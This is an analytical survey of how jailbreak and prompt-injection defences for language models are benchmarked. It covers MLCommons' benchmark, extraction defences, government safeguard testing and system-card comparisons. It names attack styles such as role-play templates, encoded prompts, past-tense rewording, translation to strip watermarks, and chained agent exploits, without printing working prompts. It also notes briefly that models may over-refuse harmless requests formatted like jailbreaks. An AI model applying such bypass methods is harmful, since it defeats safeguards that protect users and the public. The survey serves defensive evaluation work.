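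The jailbreak benchmark reuses AILuminate's definition of harm. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) describes version 0.5, from October 2025, in which 39 open systems received 1,200 harmful requests, first unchanged and then rewritten as jailbreaks. The share of safe answers fell from 79.89% to 60.07%. MLCommons' results page, *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, shows a lower grade under attack for 35 of the 39 systems. MLCommons did not name the systems, in line with its policy for benchmarks still in development.

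Goel and colleagues also found that the score depended heavily on the choice of attacks. A few attacks had a large effect, and because the benchmark weighted all attacks equally, adding weak ones made every system look safer. Version 0.7 addressed this problem in February 2026. MLCommons stressed that it was a classification of attacks, not a new benchmark. It sorts single-prompt attacks by how they work and assigns each to exactly one of 17 types in eight categories. Testers can then state which kinds of attack a benchmark includes and which it leaves out.

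### Version 1.0, from system selection to grade

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, from October 2026, is the first version to carry out the whole process.

#### Systems

MLCommons wanted a selection rule that others could apply to get the same list. It started with general-purpose chat models that Together AI offered as a ready-to-run service, and ranked them by the previous month's downloads from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. It then took the most downloaded models in two size classes, "accessible" (up to 31 billion parameters) and "large" (more than 31 billion), with at most one model per developer in each class.

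This rule leaves little room for favouritism, which matters because people from Google, Microsoft and Nvidia helped to write the paper and two of the tested models are Google's. The rule selected ten systems, but Together AI changed its catalogue soon afterwards, and two could not complete the test as a result. A provider's change thus disrupted even a benchmark of open models, although anyone with enough hardware could still run the two missing systems.

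MLCommons has left out closed models for now because it could not control whether their providers would keep the test prompts, and because the providers' terms of service may forbid attacks.

#### Seeds and attacks

A seed is a harmful request before an attack rewrites it. MLCommons ran about 12,000 public AILuminate prompts on 12 systems and kept those that drew an unsafe answer from at least two. For each of 11 hazards, or types of harm, it ranked the remaining prompts by how many systems had answered them safely and took the top 75. Two reviewers then chose 24 per hazard that were clear and easy to rewrite, giving 264 seeds. Most systems refuse these requests but some answer them, so the benchmark's rates do not describe harmful requests in general.

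The 12 attacks came from published research, practitioners' reports and community submissions, with at least one from each of the eight categories. MLCommons tried different settings of each attack on three open models and kept those that worked best. Every attack is a single text prompt that does not adapt to the system's replies. MLCommons later dropped one attack from the results because the judge could not handle it, which left one category without a score.

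#### The Resilience Gap

Each system received every seed in its plain form and also in rewritten forms, with the same settings. The Resilience Gap is the resulting drop in safe answers:

Resilience Gap = share of safe answers to plain requests − share of safe answers under attack.

If a system answers 90% of plain requests safely and 75% of attacks, its gap is 15 percentage points. Because the plain requests are the control, this gap measures the effect of the attacks, not of a defence. To measure a defence, a tester would have to run both sets of prompts with and without it.

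#### Judging and grading

A group of language models scores each answer on two scales from 0 to 2. "Legitimization" measures whether the answer treats the harmful act as acceptable, and "Enablement" measures whether it helps someone carry it out. For most hazards, a 2 on either scale makes the answer unsafe, even if, for example, it condemns a crime before explaining how to commit it. For privacy and sexual content, only Enablement counts.

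A system gets the top grade, "Excellent", if no more than 0.1% of its answers are unsafe. The other grades depend on the ratio of its unsafe rate to that of a reference system, the second-safest accessible model on plain requests:

| Ratio to the reference | Grade |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.5 | Very Good |
| Between 0.5 and 1.5 | Good |
| From 1.5 to just under 3 | Fair |
| 3 or more | Poor |

A system's grade can therefore change when the reference changes. A system with 12% unsafe answers is "Good" if the reference has 10%, but "Fair" if the reference has 7%. Version 1.0 has three accessible models and uses the middle one as the reference, so replacing one model could shift every grade.

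### What the results show about the benchmark

Across the eight systems and the 11 scored attacks, the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a Resilience Gap of 7.57 percentage points. The table shows five of the hazards.

| Hazard | Unsafe, plain requests | Unsafe, under attack | Resilience Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 |
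| Child sexual exploitation | 5.21% | 14.78% | 9.57 |
| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% | 4.08 |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 |
| All 11 hazards | 11.08% | 18.65% | 7.57 |

The gaps were largest for hazards where systems most reliably refused plain requests. MLCommons attributes this to attacks having more refusals to overcome. The unsafe-answer rates for plain requests come from small samples. Eight systems each answered 24 seed prompts per hazard, giving 192 answers, so the 1.56% rate for violent crimes represents three unsafe answers.

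#### Systems that looked safer under attack

Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 gave fewer unsafe answers to the attacks than to the plain requests. MLCommons suggests several possible reasons, and its data can't distinguish between them:

- The system recognised the request as a jailbreak and refused it.
- The system did not understand the rewritten request, so its answer was harmless.
- The system gave a harmful answer in a disguised form that the judge did not understand.

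Training a system to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak would make it safer, but it might also refuse harmless requests in the same format. MLCommons may test for such refusals separately in future. It could put harmless requests into the attack formats, much as JailbreakBench pairs each harmful goal with a harmless one. A system that refused these too would be reacting to the format rather than the harm.

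Some attacks may succeed less often than others because the model can't decode the request. Role-play and similar templates succeeded 35.7% of the time, while attacks such as encoding the request or altering its characters succeeded between 12.0% and 14.9% of the time. A more capable successor might decode the same request and comply, even if its safety training were no worse.

#### The small panel

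The Resilience Gap differed sharply between the size classes. The three accessible models averaged about 21 points, close to the 19.8 points in version 0.5. Since the average over all eight systems was 7.57, the five large models must have averaged (8 × 7.57 − 3 × 21) / 5, or about −0.5 points, which means that as a group they showed no measured loss of safety under attack.

This does not establish that larger models resist jailbreaks better. Each system's plain rate comes from 264 answers. At the average rate of 11%, the margin of error is about four points at 95% confidence, which is more than the 3.3-point gap for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B. The comparison also depends on the boundary between classes. Gemma 4 31B is in the large class, although the size in its name is the limit for accessible models. It may have slightly more than 31 billion parameters, but moving it to the accessible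 class would lower that class's average gap to below 16 points.

One of the three accessible models, Qwen 2.5 7B, was also at a disadvantage because MLCommons had used it to choose attack settings and one attack used it to write prompts, against the benchmark's rules. MLCommons noticed the overlap after the run and kept the results. It calculated that removing that attack could lower Qwen's unsafe rate R by at most (1 − R)/10, which would not change its grade. If R were 30%, the reduction would be at most seven percentage points. This calculation covers the prompts Qwen helped to write, but not any advantage the other attacks gained when MLCommons tuned their settings on Qwen.

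#### A judge that sees too much harm

MLCommons compared its judge with human labels on 859 answers. The judge missed 16.4% of the unsafe answers and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones as unsafe. MLCommons deliberately chose a judge that misses few unsafe answers, accepting that it would raise more false alarms.

These error rates can't apply to the benchmark as a whole. If the judge flagged 37.9% of safe answers there, even perfectly safe systems would appear to give unsafe answers 37.9% of the time, but the reported rate under attack was only 18.65%. The most likely explanation is that the benchmark contained many plain refusals, which are easy to judge, while the labelled sample contained more difficult answers. The standard correction for judge errors therefore can't recover the true rates, because it would give a negative number.

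False alarms could also create a Resilience Gap where none exists. Suppose 10% of answers are unsafe both with and without an attack, and the judge catches all of them. If it also wrongly flags 1% of safe answers to plain requests and 9.4% of safe answers to attacks, the measured unsafe rates will be 10.9% and 18.5%, a gap of 7.6 points. The data don't show that this happened, but MLCommons found answers to jailbreaks much harder to judge than answers to plain requests, and it warns that the judge's errors may differ between the two. Comparing systems with a reference removes only the errors that all of them share.

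The human labels have limits too. Nine reviewers labelled the same 40 answers and agreed well on which were unsafe (0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), but less well on Legitimization (0.54) and Enablement (0.63). A single person labelled the rest.

#### Plans for the next version

MLCommons calls version 1.0 a "design study", a first run meant to show which parts of the process add the most uncertainty so that the next version can improve them. Human labels seemed to depend more on which system had written the answer than on who labelled it, so MLCommons plans to collect labels for answers from more systems. It also says that the 24 seeds per hazard are the smallest sample in the process and the easiest to enlarge. For version 1.1, it has announced a new judge, more carefully checked labels, more attacks and a more thorough way of selecting systems.

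This is a sensible use of a first release, but each improvement will make new scores harder to compare with old ones. If MLCommons tested a few of the same systems on both versions, it could separate the effects of changes in the benchmark from those of changes in the models.

### The secret attack set

Anyone can download the eight models, but an outsider can't repeat the test because MLCommons does not say which attacks it used or publish the rewritten prompts. It also withholds the attack code and the names and instructions of the judge models.

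MLCommons gives two reasons against publishing attacks. Published attacks could help people misuse AI systems, especially open models, which developers cannot patch once people have downloaded them. Developers could also train their systems on the published prompts and raise their scores without making the systems safer in general. JailbreakBench illustrates the second problem. After the success rate of its prompts on OpenAI's models fell to about 5%, outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had blocked those particular prompts or made the models more resistant overall.

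Chao and colleagues considered the risk of misuse but still published their prompts. They argued that the code for most attacks was already public, that a search engine could find most of the harmful information, and that developers could use the prompts to train safer models. This reasoning is sound enough for a research collection of 100 goals, but weaker for a ranking that companies want to win, because they could train on the prompts that determine their grades.

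Keeping the benchmark secret does not remove the incentive to overfit, and for now it is only partly secret. MLCommons took the seed prompts from AILuminate's public practice set, so developers can train on these plain requests but not on the attacks. Future versions are to use AILuminate's private official set.

The arrangement partly follows Kerckhoffs' principle, which allows a secret key but not a secret design. MLCommons publishes its selection rules, its definition of harm and the judge's error rates, while the hidden prompts work like a key that it can replace. But hiding the judge models conceals part of the design. MLCommons states that no tested system served as a judge, but readers can't check whether a judge and a tested system came from the same developer. A shared developer might make the judge more likely to miss that system's harmful answers.

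To compensate for the secrecy, MLCommons keeps every prompt, answer, human label and score, and lets authorised auditors and trusted researchers examine them under agreed conditions. So far, one of its member organisations has reviewed the attack code. A member knows the benchmark well but has some stake in its success, so a review by an outside critic would be stronger evidence. Reviewers can find mistakes in the recorded run, but other researchers can't try a new defence against the same attacks unless MLCommons runs the test for them.

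MLCommons also withholds each system's results for individual hazards. It assessed these results by the worst harm they could realistically cause, because nobody can take back a published result. Child-safety experts advised that results for named systems would help organisations that respond to child sexual exploitation. MLCommons expects to publish these results in a later version, once it can give margins of error that account for the judge's mistakes.

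### A matched comparison of defences against copying

Another benchmark from October 2026 applies the same approach to model extraction, in which someone copies a model by asking it many questions and training a smaller model on the answers. In *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested six attacks and ten defences on open models and published their code. In each comparison, they kept the original model, the smaller model and the number of questions the same, but used each attack's own methods for choosing questions and training the smaller model.

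No attack was best on every measure. With 1,000 questions each, three of the six attacks produced copies that scored about 61% on general tests. One of these three copies gave the answers least like the original's, because its attack kept only the final answer from each response. The copy most like the original scored 59%.

How well a defence worked depended on the attack. One defence alters the model's answers to make them poor training material. It clearly weakened copies of the model made by an attack that generates its own follow-up questions, but had little effect on two attacks that use a fixed list of questions. Two detectors for suspicious questions also recognised the attack that generates questions, but could hardly distinguish fixed-list questions from normal traffic. A company that tested these defences only against generated questions would overestimate its protection.

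Liu and colleagues do not rank all the defences together, because some try to spoil the copy, some try to detect the attacker, and others try to prove afterwards that a model is a copy. Some of this last group hide a mark in the answers that should reappear in any model trained on those answers. The marks often did not survive the training. Attackers could weaken one kind of mark further by translating the answers into French and back, but this reduced the copy's accuracy from about 58% to 49%, which a test of the mark alone would not have shown.

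Since nothing else changed between the runs, Liu and colleagues can attribute these differences to how attacks and defences interact. On a live service, a hidden filter or an update could have produced the same pattern. However, they tested defences on one pair of Qwen models, so the results may differ for other models.

### Simple problems or real systems

*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) argues that academic researchers should work mostly on open models and on much narrower problems. Rando and colleagues reached a similar diagnosis independently. Both teams fear a repeat of the failed defences of image classifiers. Schwinn and colleagues expect fewer of the failures to be caught this time, because attacking large language models costs more and few researchers have the resources or incentive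 to recheck other people's defences.

One of their proposals is to test whether an attack can make a model use slurs, since a program can detect a slur far more reliably than it can judge harm in general. Another is to train a model to reveal a secret key only when it receives a particular hidden input. Researchers would then know that a successful attack exists, so they could attribute a failed search to a weakness in the search rather than to a sound defence. The result is also easy to check, because the model either reveals the key or doesn't.

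Schwinn and colleagues also set out the main objections to their position. Real attackers have to get past filters and account monitoring as well as the model, and a simplified test may miss weaknesses that appear only when these parts interact. Image classifiers that resisted tiny changes to pixels still failed when the colours or weather in a picture changed. People have also found jailbreaks that automated attacks missed, such as putting a harmful request in the past tense. AI systems also improve so quickly that a solution to a simplified problem may be obsolete before anyone can use it.

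The *AI Security Leaderboard* takes the realistic approach of ranking leading models by how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). A buyer or regulator can use that figure directly, but it does not show which part of a system made the attack expensive, and it can go out of date with the next update.

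The objections are stronger against simple tasks than against open systems. Researchers could build an open system with a model, a system prompt, input and output filters and account limits, publish every part, and let skilled people attack it however they like. That test would be realistic and repeatable. It would still lack the secret parts of commercial products, but it could show how layers interact, which tests on a single model can't. Schwinn and colleagues accept that the security of commercial products matters, and suggest that companies give researchers access to versions guaranteed not to change for a set period.

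### When a ranking carries over to a closed product

A ranking of defences on an open model applies to anyone who runs that model with the same settings and no other defences. It applies to a closed product only if the product's hidden parts don't change the order. A hidden filter can reverse the order when it stops the same attacks as the better wrapper, as in the earlier example of two wrappers.

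JailbreakBench provides some direct evidence, because Chao and colleagues tested the same attacks and defences on open and closed models. The strongest attack overall, an automated search, succeeded 90% of the time on Llama 2 and 78% of the time on GPT-4. But a popular handwritten template that worked well on Vicuna failed every time on Llama 2 and on both OpenAI models. A researcher who had tested the template only on Vicuna would have greatly overestimated its success on the closed models, while one who had tested it on Llama 2 would have correctly predicted its failure.

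Of the three defences in the main comparison, the one that deletes parts of a prompt and checks what remains looked the strongest overall. A filter for strange text stopped only the attack that produces strange text. These results suggest that a defence's basic strengths and limits can carry over from open to closed models, but they are weak evidence about determined attackers because the team reused attacks developed on the undefended models.

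Under stronger attacks, the ranking of defences may not even carry over from one closed model to another. When Nasr and colleagues attacked seven defences with an automated search, the results on Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 Mini had a rank correlation of about −0.1, so the ranking on one model did not predict the ranking on the other. Chance may explain part of the disagreement, but if the underlying model can change the ranking this much, a ranking from a single open model is a poor basis for choosing a defence for a closed one.

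A ranking is more likely to carry over to a closed product if one defence leads by a wide margin on several different open models, including some that already have filters. Wide margins also persisted more often than narrow ones when Wang and colleagues compared API scores with scores from chatbot websites. A researcher can then test only the leading defences on the product itself, alongside an undefended control. This takes far fewer queries than testing every candidate that way.

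MLCommons predicts that complete systems with filters will resist attacks better than models alone, and that systems built on more resilient models will do better still. If this is right, a ranking of open models would help predict how products built on them will rank. Version 1.0 can't test the prediction because it covers only models, but the method needs no access to a system's internal parts, so MLCommons could also run it on complete systems.

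## Testing with the developer's cooperation

An open benchmark can't include the secret filters of a commercial product, but the company can give chosen testers internal access. They can then separate the effects of the system's components, which is usually impossible with outside queries. However, the company decides how much access to give, and most of the results stay private.

### What the developer has to provide

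To compare defences properly on a closed system, a tester needs five things from its developer:

- a frozen copy of the whole system, including its filters and system prompt, that stays the same until the test ends
- logs that show which component acted on each request and how close the request came to its threshold
- a way to switch off each filter separately, and a version of the model without its training to refuse, often called a "helpful-only" model
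- relief from account bans, so that a search for attacks doesn't end when the tester runs out of accounts
- notice of changes to the public product, so that everyone knows when results from the frozen copy no longer describe it.

If the developer exempts a tester's accounts from bans, the results need to be read differently, because real attackers don't get that exemption. The tester should also report when the live product would have suspended each account, though a real attacker might get past that point by opening new accounts or sending less obvious attacks.

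### What removing a component reveals

Suppose a system consists of an input filter, a model trained to refuse harmful requests, and an output filter. A tester sends the same 1,000 attacks to five versions of it.

| Version | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|
| Everything on | 20 |
| Input filter off | 30 |
| Output filter off | 40 |
| Both filters off | 300 |
| Helpful-only model, both filters on | 160 |

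An outside tester would see only the first row, a success rate of 2%. The fourth row shows that the model alone stops 700 of the attacks, so the two filters together reduce the remaining 300 to 20.

Of the 300 attacks that get past the model, both filters would catch 250, so each filter backs up the other. Removing one filter at a time makes both look almost useless, because only 10 more attacks succeed without the input filter and 20 more without the output filter. A developer who dropped both after seeing these results would raise the success rate from 2% to 30%. An outside tester could also miss the failure of one filter. If the output filter stopped working, the success rate would rise only to 4%, but the system would have no backup against those 250 attacks.

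For a system with five components, removing them one at a time takes six runs, including one with everything on. Removing each pair as well takes ten more runs and exposes the backup in the example. Testing all possible combinations would take 32 runs in total.

If the list of attacks is fixed, a single run on a frozen copy can give the results for all four settings of the two filters. The developer runs both filters on every request and answer and records what each would block, but lets everything through. The helpful-only model still needs its own run, and an adaptive attacker must search again for each version.

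Testing the filters separately and multiplying their miss rates would give the wrong answer if they tend to miss the same attacks. In the example, the input filter misses 40 of the 300 attacks that get past the model, and the output filter misses 30. If their misses were unrelated, about four attacks would pass both, but 20 do. Eslamimehr (2026), in *SAGE*, gives an upper bound for filters that can fail together:

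P(all filters miss) ≤ γ + (1 − γ) × ε₁ × ε₂ × …

Here γ is the largest probability of a shared failure, such as a blind spot that comes from common training data, and each ε is the largest miss rate of one filter when no shared failure occurs. Two unrelated filters that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss 1%. With a 5% chance of a shared failure, the bound is about 6%. Adding filters would shrink only the second term, so the bound could not fall below 5%.

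Developers have published a few results for systems with components removed. Anthropic tested its Claude extension for Chrome against an adaptive attacker that combined known prompt injection techniques and had 100 attempts in each test environment. The table gives the attack success rates Anthropic reported for four models.

| Model | Model alone | With the original safeguards | With improved safeguards |
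|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 8.0% of the time against the model alone (first column) and 7.6% of the time with the original safeguards. Each figure rests on about 2,200 to 3,200 attempts, so the difference could easily be chance. Someone who could attack only the safeguarded system would have seen only the 7.6% and might have credited the safeguards with much of the protection, when nearly all of it came from the model. On all four models, the improved safeguards stopped between 80% and 86% of the attacks that got past the model alone. Anthropic ran the test itself. It treated the safeguards as a single block, so the figures don't show which part was responsible.

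The effect of removing safeguards also depends on where the model is working. VentureBeat reports figures from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded even without safeguards, so adding them could not lower the success rate further. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning, attackers succeeded within 200 attempts 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

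System prompts can serve as safeguards too. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that the safety instructions in claude.ai's system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests, compared with using the API without a system prompt. This held for both single prompts and conversations. A cleaner test would add and remove the instructions within the same interface, since a website and an API can differ in other ways.

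### How the British and American institutes test safeguards

Two government bodies have tested safeguards with special access: the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI signed its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute (NIST, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*).

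OpenAI and Anthropic described the access they gave in posts from September 2025. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* lists the access given to UK AISI for its work on safeguards against biological misuse. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* lists the access given to both institutes.

| Type of access | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
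| Safeguards before release | Prototypes | Prototypes |
| Less protected versions | Helpful-only models | A range from no protection to full safeguards |
| Removal of components | Selected measures switched off | Several configurations |
| Feedback the public doesn't get | The reasoning of the monitoring models | Live scores from the classifiers |
| Documents | Internal policy on biological misuse and details of the safeguards' design | Architecture, known weaknesses, internal reports and detailed content rules |
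| Account bans | Disabled | Not mentioned |

Neither post mentions a frozen copy of the system, and OpenAI's process would not have allowed one for long. UK AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and UK AISI attacked it again. This is a good way to improve a defence, but it makes two defences hard to compare because the system under test changes after each round.

Anthropic explains that testers could first develop an attack on an unprotected model and then refine it against stronger protection, which can save a lot of effort. Suppose a system has three layers, and one in ten attack variants gets past each layer, independently of the others. A tester who sees only the final result would need to try about 1,000 variants to find one that passes all three. A tester who can work on one layer at a time would need only about 30, provided each solution still works when the next layer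 is added.

#### What the tests found

UK AISI worked on OpenAI's biological safeguards from May 2025 until the release of GPT-5 that August, and the two teams met roughly weekly. OpenAI received more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses and responded by fixing the product, correcting how it enforced its policies, and retraining its classifiers. Some of the weaknesses were in the product's configuration and let harmful material in or out without triggering moderation. Testing the classifiers alone would have missed these weaknesses, because the material never reached the classifiers.

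By the end, according to OpenAI, UK AISI considered the full system much stronger. Universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of harmful requests, now required sophisticated techniques, and developing them triggered many moderation flags. With normal enforcement, OpenAI would probably have noticed and banned the attacker. UK AISI could see this only because OpenAI recorded the flags without stopping the attacks.

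In July 2025, CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI found two new software flaws but at first considered them useless to an attacker because of the product's other protections. It then combined them with an attack on the AI agent, and this worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where they were logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The flaws had looked harmless on their own, which is a practical reason to test a whole system as well as its parts.

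Both institutes attacked several versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, filters that detect jailbreaks, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. One universal jailbreak led Anthropic to restructure the safeguards rather than just fix that one vulnerability. UK AISI reports dozens of vulnerabilities across its work with the two companies.

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) covers a wider group of systems. The institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, and the jailbroken systems' answers were almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. In one test of biological safeguards, an expert took ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness. Breaking the safeguards of a system released six months later took over seven hours and required a new attack.

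The time experts need to break a system is a useful measure when every system eventually fails, because the final success rates would all be high and would not distinguish the systems. But each time comes from one search, and a tester who already knows a developer's safeguards will probably be faster than a newcomer. The times also vary by topic. UK AISI often found jailbreaks much more easily on non-biology topics, which some companies had protected with fewer layers.

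UK AISI found almost no relation between a model's capability, measured by its score on a science test, and its resistance to attacks from the 2025 agent competition (R² = 0.097). It concluded that the strength of a system's safeguards depends mostly on how much work the developer puts into them.

#### What stayed unpublished

UK AISI doesn't name the systems in its safeguard results, and it says the report is not meant to compare developers. A buyer can therefore learn that one system took about 40 times as much effort to break as another, but not which systems they were. UK AISI also withholds the details of high-risk tasks to prevent misuse.

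The companies' posts leave out most of the numbers needed for a comparison. OpenAI gives a success rate for CAISI's combined attack, but none for attacks on its biological safeguards before or after the repairs. It mentions over 5,000 hours of testing in three other campaigns, but doesn't say how many hours UK AISI spent. Anthropic's post gives no success rates.

UK AISI has continued this work. Its index of posts includes a February 2026 post on an automated method for finding universal jailbreaks in the best-defended systems and a May post on a partnership with Microsoft on testing safeguards. In July, it reported early lessons from attacking the monitors that AI companies use internally.

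### Published principles for testing safeguards

In February 2025, the institute set out how developers should test their own defences against misuse. UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* describes five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers the developer has in mind, and any assumptions.
2. List the planned safeguards, including those that control who gets access and those that keep the others working over time.
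3. Gather evidence that they work, such as attacks by experts, tests on fixed sets of prompts and automated attacks, and have third parties produce or review some of it.
4. Plan regular retests, because new jailbreaks will appear.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are enough, and explain why.

The third step allows evidence about the whole system or individual components. The institute also recommends sharing the final justification with outside reviewers and publishing a version without sensitive details. A companion template restates the principles as questions for developers.

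Two developers could follow all five steps and still produce results that nobody can compare, because each sets its own requirements and chooses its own attacks. The principles do let readers see these differences, for example that a claim to stop experts needs different evidence from a claim to stop novices.

UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, from May 2025, adds an example of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case has to connect a test result to a decision. For example, a developer might argue that a jailbreak takes an expert seven hours and that monitoring would detect the attempts within one hour, so the company could ban the attacker in time. A tester could then check each claim separately.

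### Comparing two system cards from 2026

Without published results from the institutes, buyers mostly rely on the developers' own system cards. The cards for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) look unusually easy to compare because both include a prompt injection test by Gray Swan with up to 15 attempts. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes an attack success rate of 2.0% for Opus 5. The figure for Astra was 8.5%.

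The two tests share a tester and a budget, but a fair comparison also needs the same attacks, configurations and judging rules:

| Condition | What matches | What could differ |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Gray Swan supplied them | Astra faced 1,810 attacks selected from the 2026 competitions. Opus 5 had its test by July, before the August round |
| Budget | 15 attempts | How much each attempt drew on the results of earlier ones |
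| Configuration | Each card tests its own company's model | Astra had its safeguards on. The Opus 5 figures identify systems by model name |
| Judge | Gray Swan ran both tests | Whether a successful attack also had to stay hidden from the user, as in most Arena scenarios |

Attack success rates can differ widely between tests even when the tester and the model's name are the same. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single strong attack from a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time. In Gray Swan's public Arena, only 0.5% of single attempts on Opus 4.5 succeeded. The benchmark's rate was about nine times the Arena's, probably because the benchmark used much stronger attacks than the average Arena participant did.

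Readers can't calculate the success rate for one number of attempts from the rate for another. On the same benchmark, attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 33.6% of the time within ten attempts and 63% within 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, 100 attempts would succeed more than 99% of the time. Some targets must be much harder than others, so when a company reports only single attempts, readers can't work out how often repeated attacks would succeed.

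Running the same model in both tests could make their results comparable. Anthropic's card reports an attack success rate of 20.0% within 15 attempts for GPT-5.6 Sol. If Gray Swan also ran Sol under the conditions of the Astra test and the rate was about 20%, the two tests would probably be similar in difficulty. If the rate was 60%, the Astra test would be much harder, and Astra's 8.5% would look better.

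The Opus 5 card is stronger evidence for comparisons within its own table, because all the models there faced the same benchmark with the same budget. Attacks on the best competitor, Meta's Muse Spark, succeeded 16.5% of the time, about eight times the rate for Opus 5. That gap is too large to dismiss, although Anthropic chose which test to publish and could not control hidden filters on competitors' models without those companies' help. The table doesn't include Astra, which OpenAI released later.

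The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample, the 95% upper bound on the success rate would still be about 2.3%, higher than the model's 2.0% in Gray Swan's general test. The result is good news about the browser product, but it doesn't establish that prompt injection no longer works on the model.

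The jailbreak results in the cards do not support a comparison between the companies. Astra's 91.5% refusal rate comes from OpenAI's own set of prompts. OpenAI cites such offline tests and a programme of finding and fixing jailbreaks as evidence that Astra is more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol. Both can show progress from one OpenAI model to the next, but neither included Anthropic's models.

Eslamimehr also argues that system cards do not provide comparable measurements across companies, because the systems, tests and tools differ. An outsider can give every company's model the same test, and he sent 84 cases to each of ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Judge models successfully scored only 375 of the 794 responses. After correcting for multiple comparisons, he found no reliable differences between the Claude or Gemini models and OpenAI's GPT-5 or GPT-5.5. The study could have missed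 real differences, because it collected only one answer per prompt and fewer than half the responses were scored.

### Proposals for reports on whole systems

*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, addresses the gaps in system cards most directly. It makes seven recommendations under four principles:

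- Companies should report results on shared benchmarks, including wrong refusals, how easily attackers can bypass the safeguards, and how the model performs once they do.
- They should report separately for each major way they offer a model, since the safeguards may differ.
- They should state how safeguards will become stricter as models become more useful for biological work, and how they will reassess them after new findings.
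- They should give vetted scientists looser settings, with extra oversight.

The second principle would have helped readers of the two system cards, because each figure would have come with its configuration. The report has not been formally peer reviewed, and its recommendations are not meant as a complete way to judge safeguards. Current evaluations mostly cover model-level safeguards, and the report offers only a preliminary framework for access controls and monitoring after release.

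Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose a broader set of measurements for deployed systems, covering the full cost of an answer, how often the system passes a request to a person, what private data it exposes, and how its behaviour changes after updates. They would set limits on severe harms, so that a system that exceeds them can't compensate by being cheap or useful on average. This approach suits the choice between a mild and a strict filter, but it is a proposal for operators and not yet a tested standard.

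#### Evidence that expires

*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes that every test result should state the exact configuration tested, the components the result depends on and an expiry date. When a component changes, only the results that depend on it become invalid. The following table applies this idea to a layered chatbot.

| Change | Results that need a retest | Results that can remain valid |
|---|---|---|
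| The input filter's threshold | The input filter and the whole system | The model with its filters off |
| The system prompt | The model's refusals, the output filter and the whole system | The input filter on a fixed list of attacks |
| The main model | Everything that depends on its answers or activations | The input filter on a fixed list of attacks |
| The rule for suspending accounts | The number of attempts before suspension | Success rates measured without suspensions |

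This would take much less work than repeating every test after every update, but it depends on a correct list of dependencies, and developers may not know all of them. For example, a filter that reads the model's activations could stop working when the model changes, even if nobody has touched the filter. The expiry date is there because new attacks can make an old result misleading even if the system stays the same.

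An outsider can apply the rule only if the developer announces every relevant change, or at least sends the tester a new configuration code each time. Srivastava, an independent researcher, says that nobody has validated the method empirically. Eslamimehr, also a sole author, proposes a signed record for each release, with a similar expiry date.

Established standards are less specific. Srivastava describes NIST's AI Risk Management Framework as a voluntary list of outcomes that includes monitoring after release, and ISO/IEC 42001 as a standard for managing AI that companies can be certified against. Neither prescribes how test results should inform the decision to release a system. A company could therefore have a certified management system and still publish a success rate without its date, budget or configuration.

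International guidance is also at an early stage. Institutes from ten members, including the European Union, Japan, Britain and the United States, form a network on AI measurement. UK AISI (2026) reports that the network completed its first best-practice guidance in July 2026. The guidance advises evaluators but doesn't give them a right to access a company's systems.

### What the law requires

The tests by UK AISI and CAISI are voluntary. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* credits OpenAI and Anthropic with providing the tools and safeguard details that made the work possible.

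*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes two laws that require some disclosure. The EU AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models that could cause harm on a very large scale. These developers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which commits them to give the EU's AI Office a framework for managing those risks. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish such a framework and sets fines of up to $1 million per violation.

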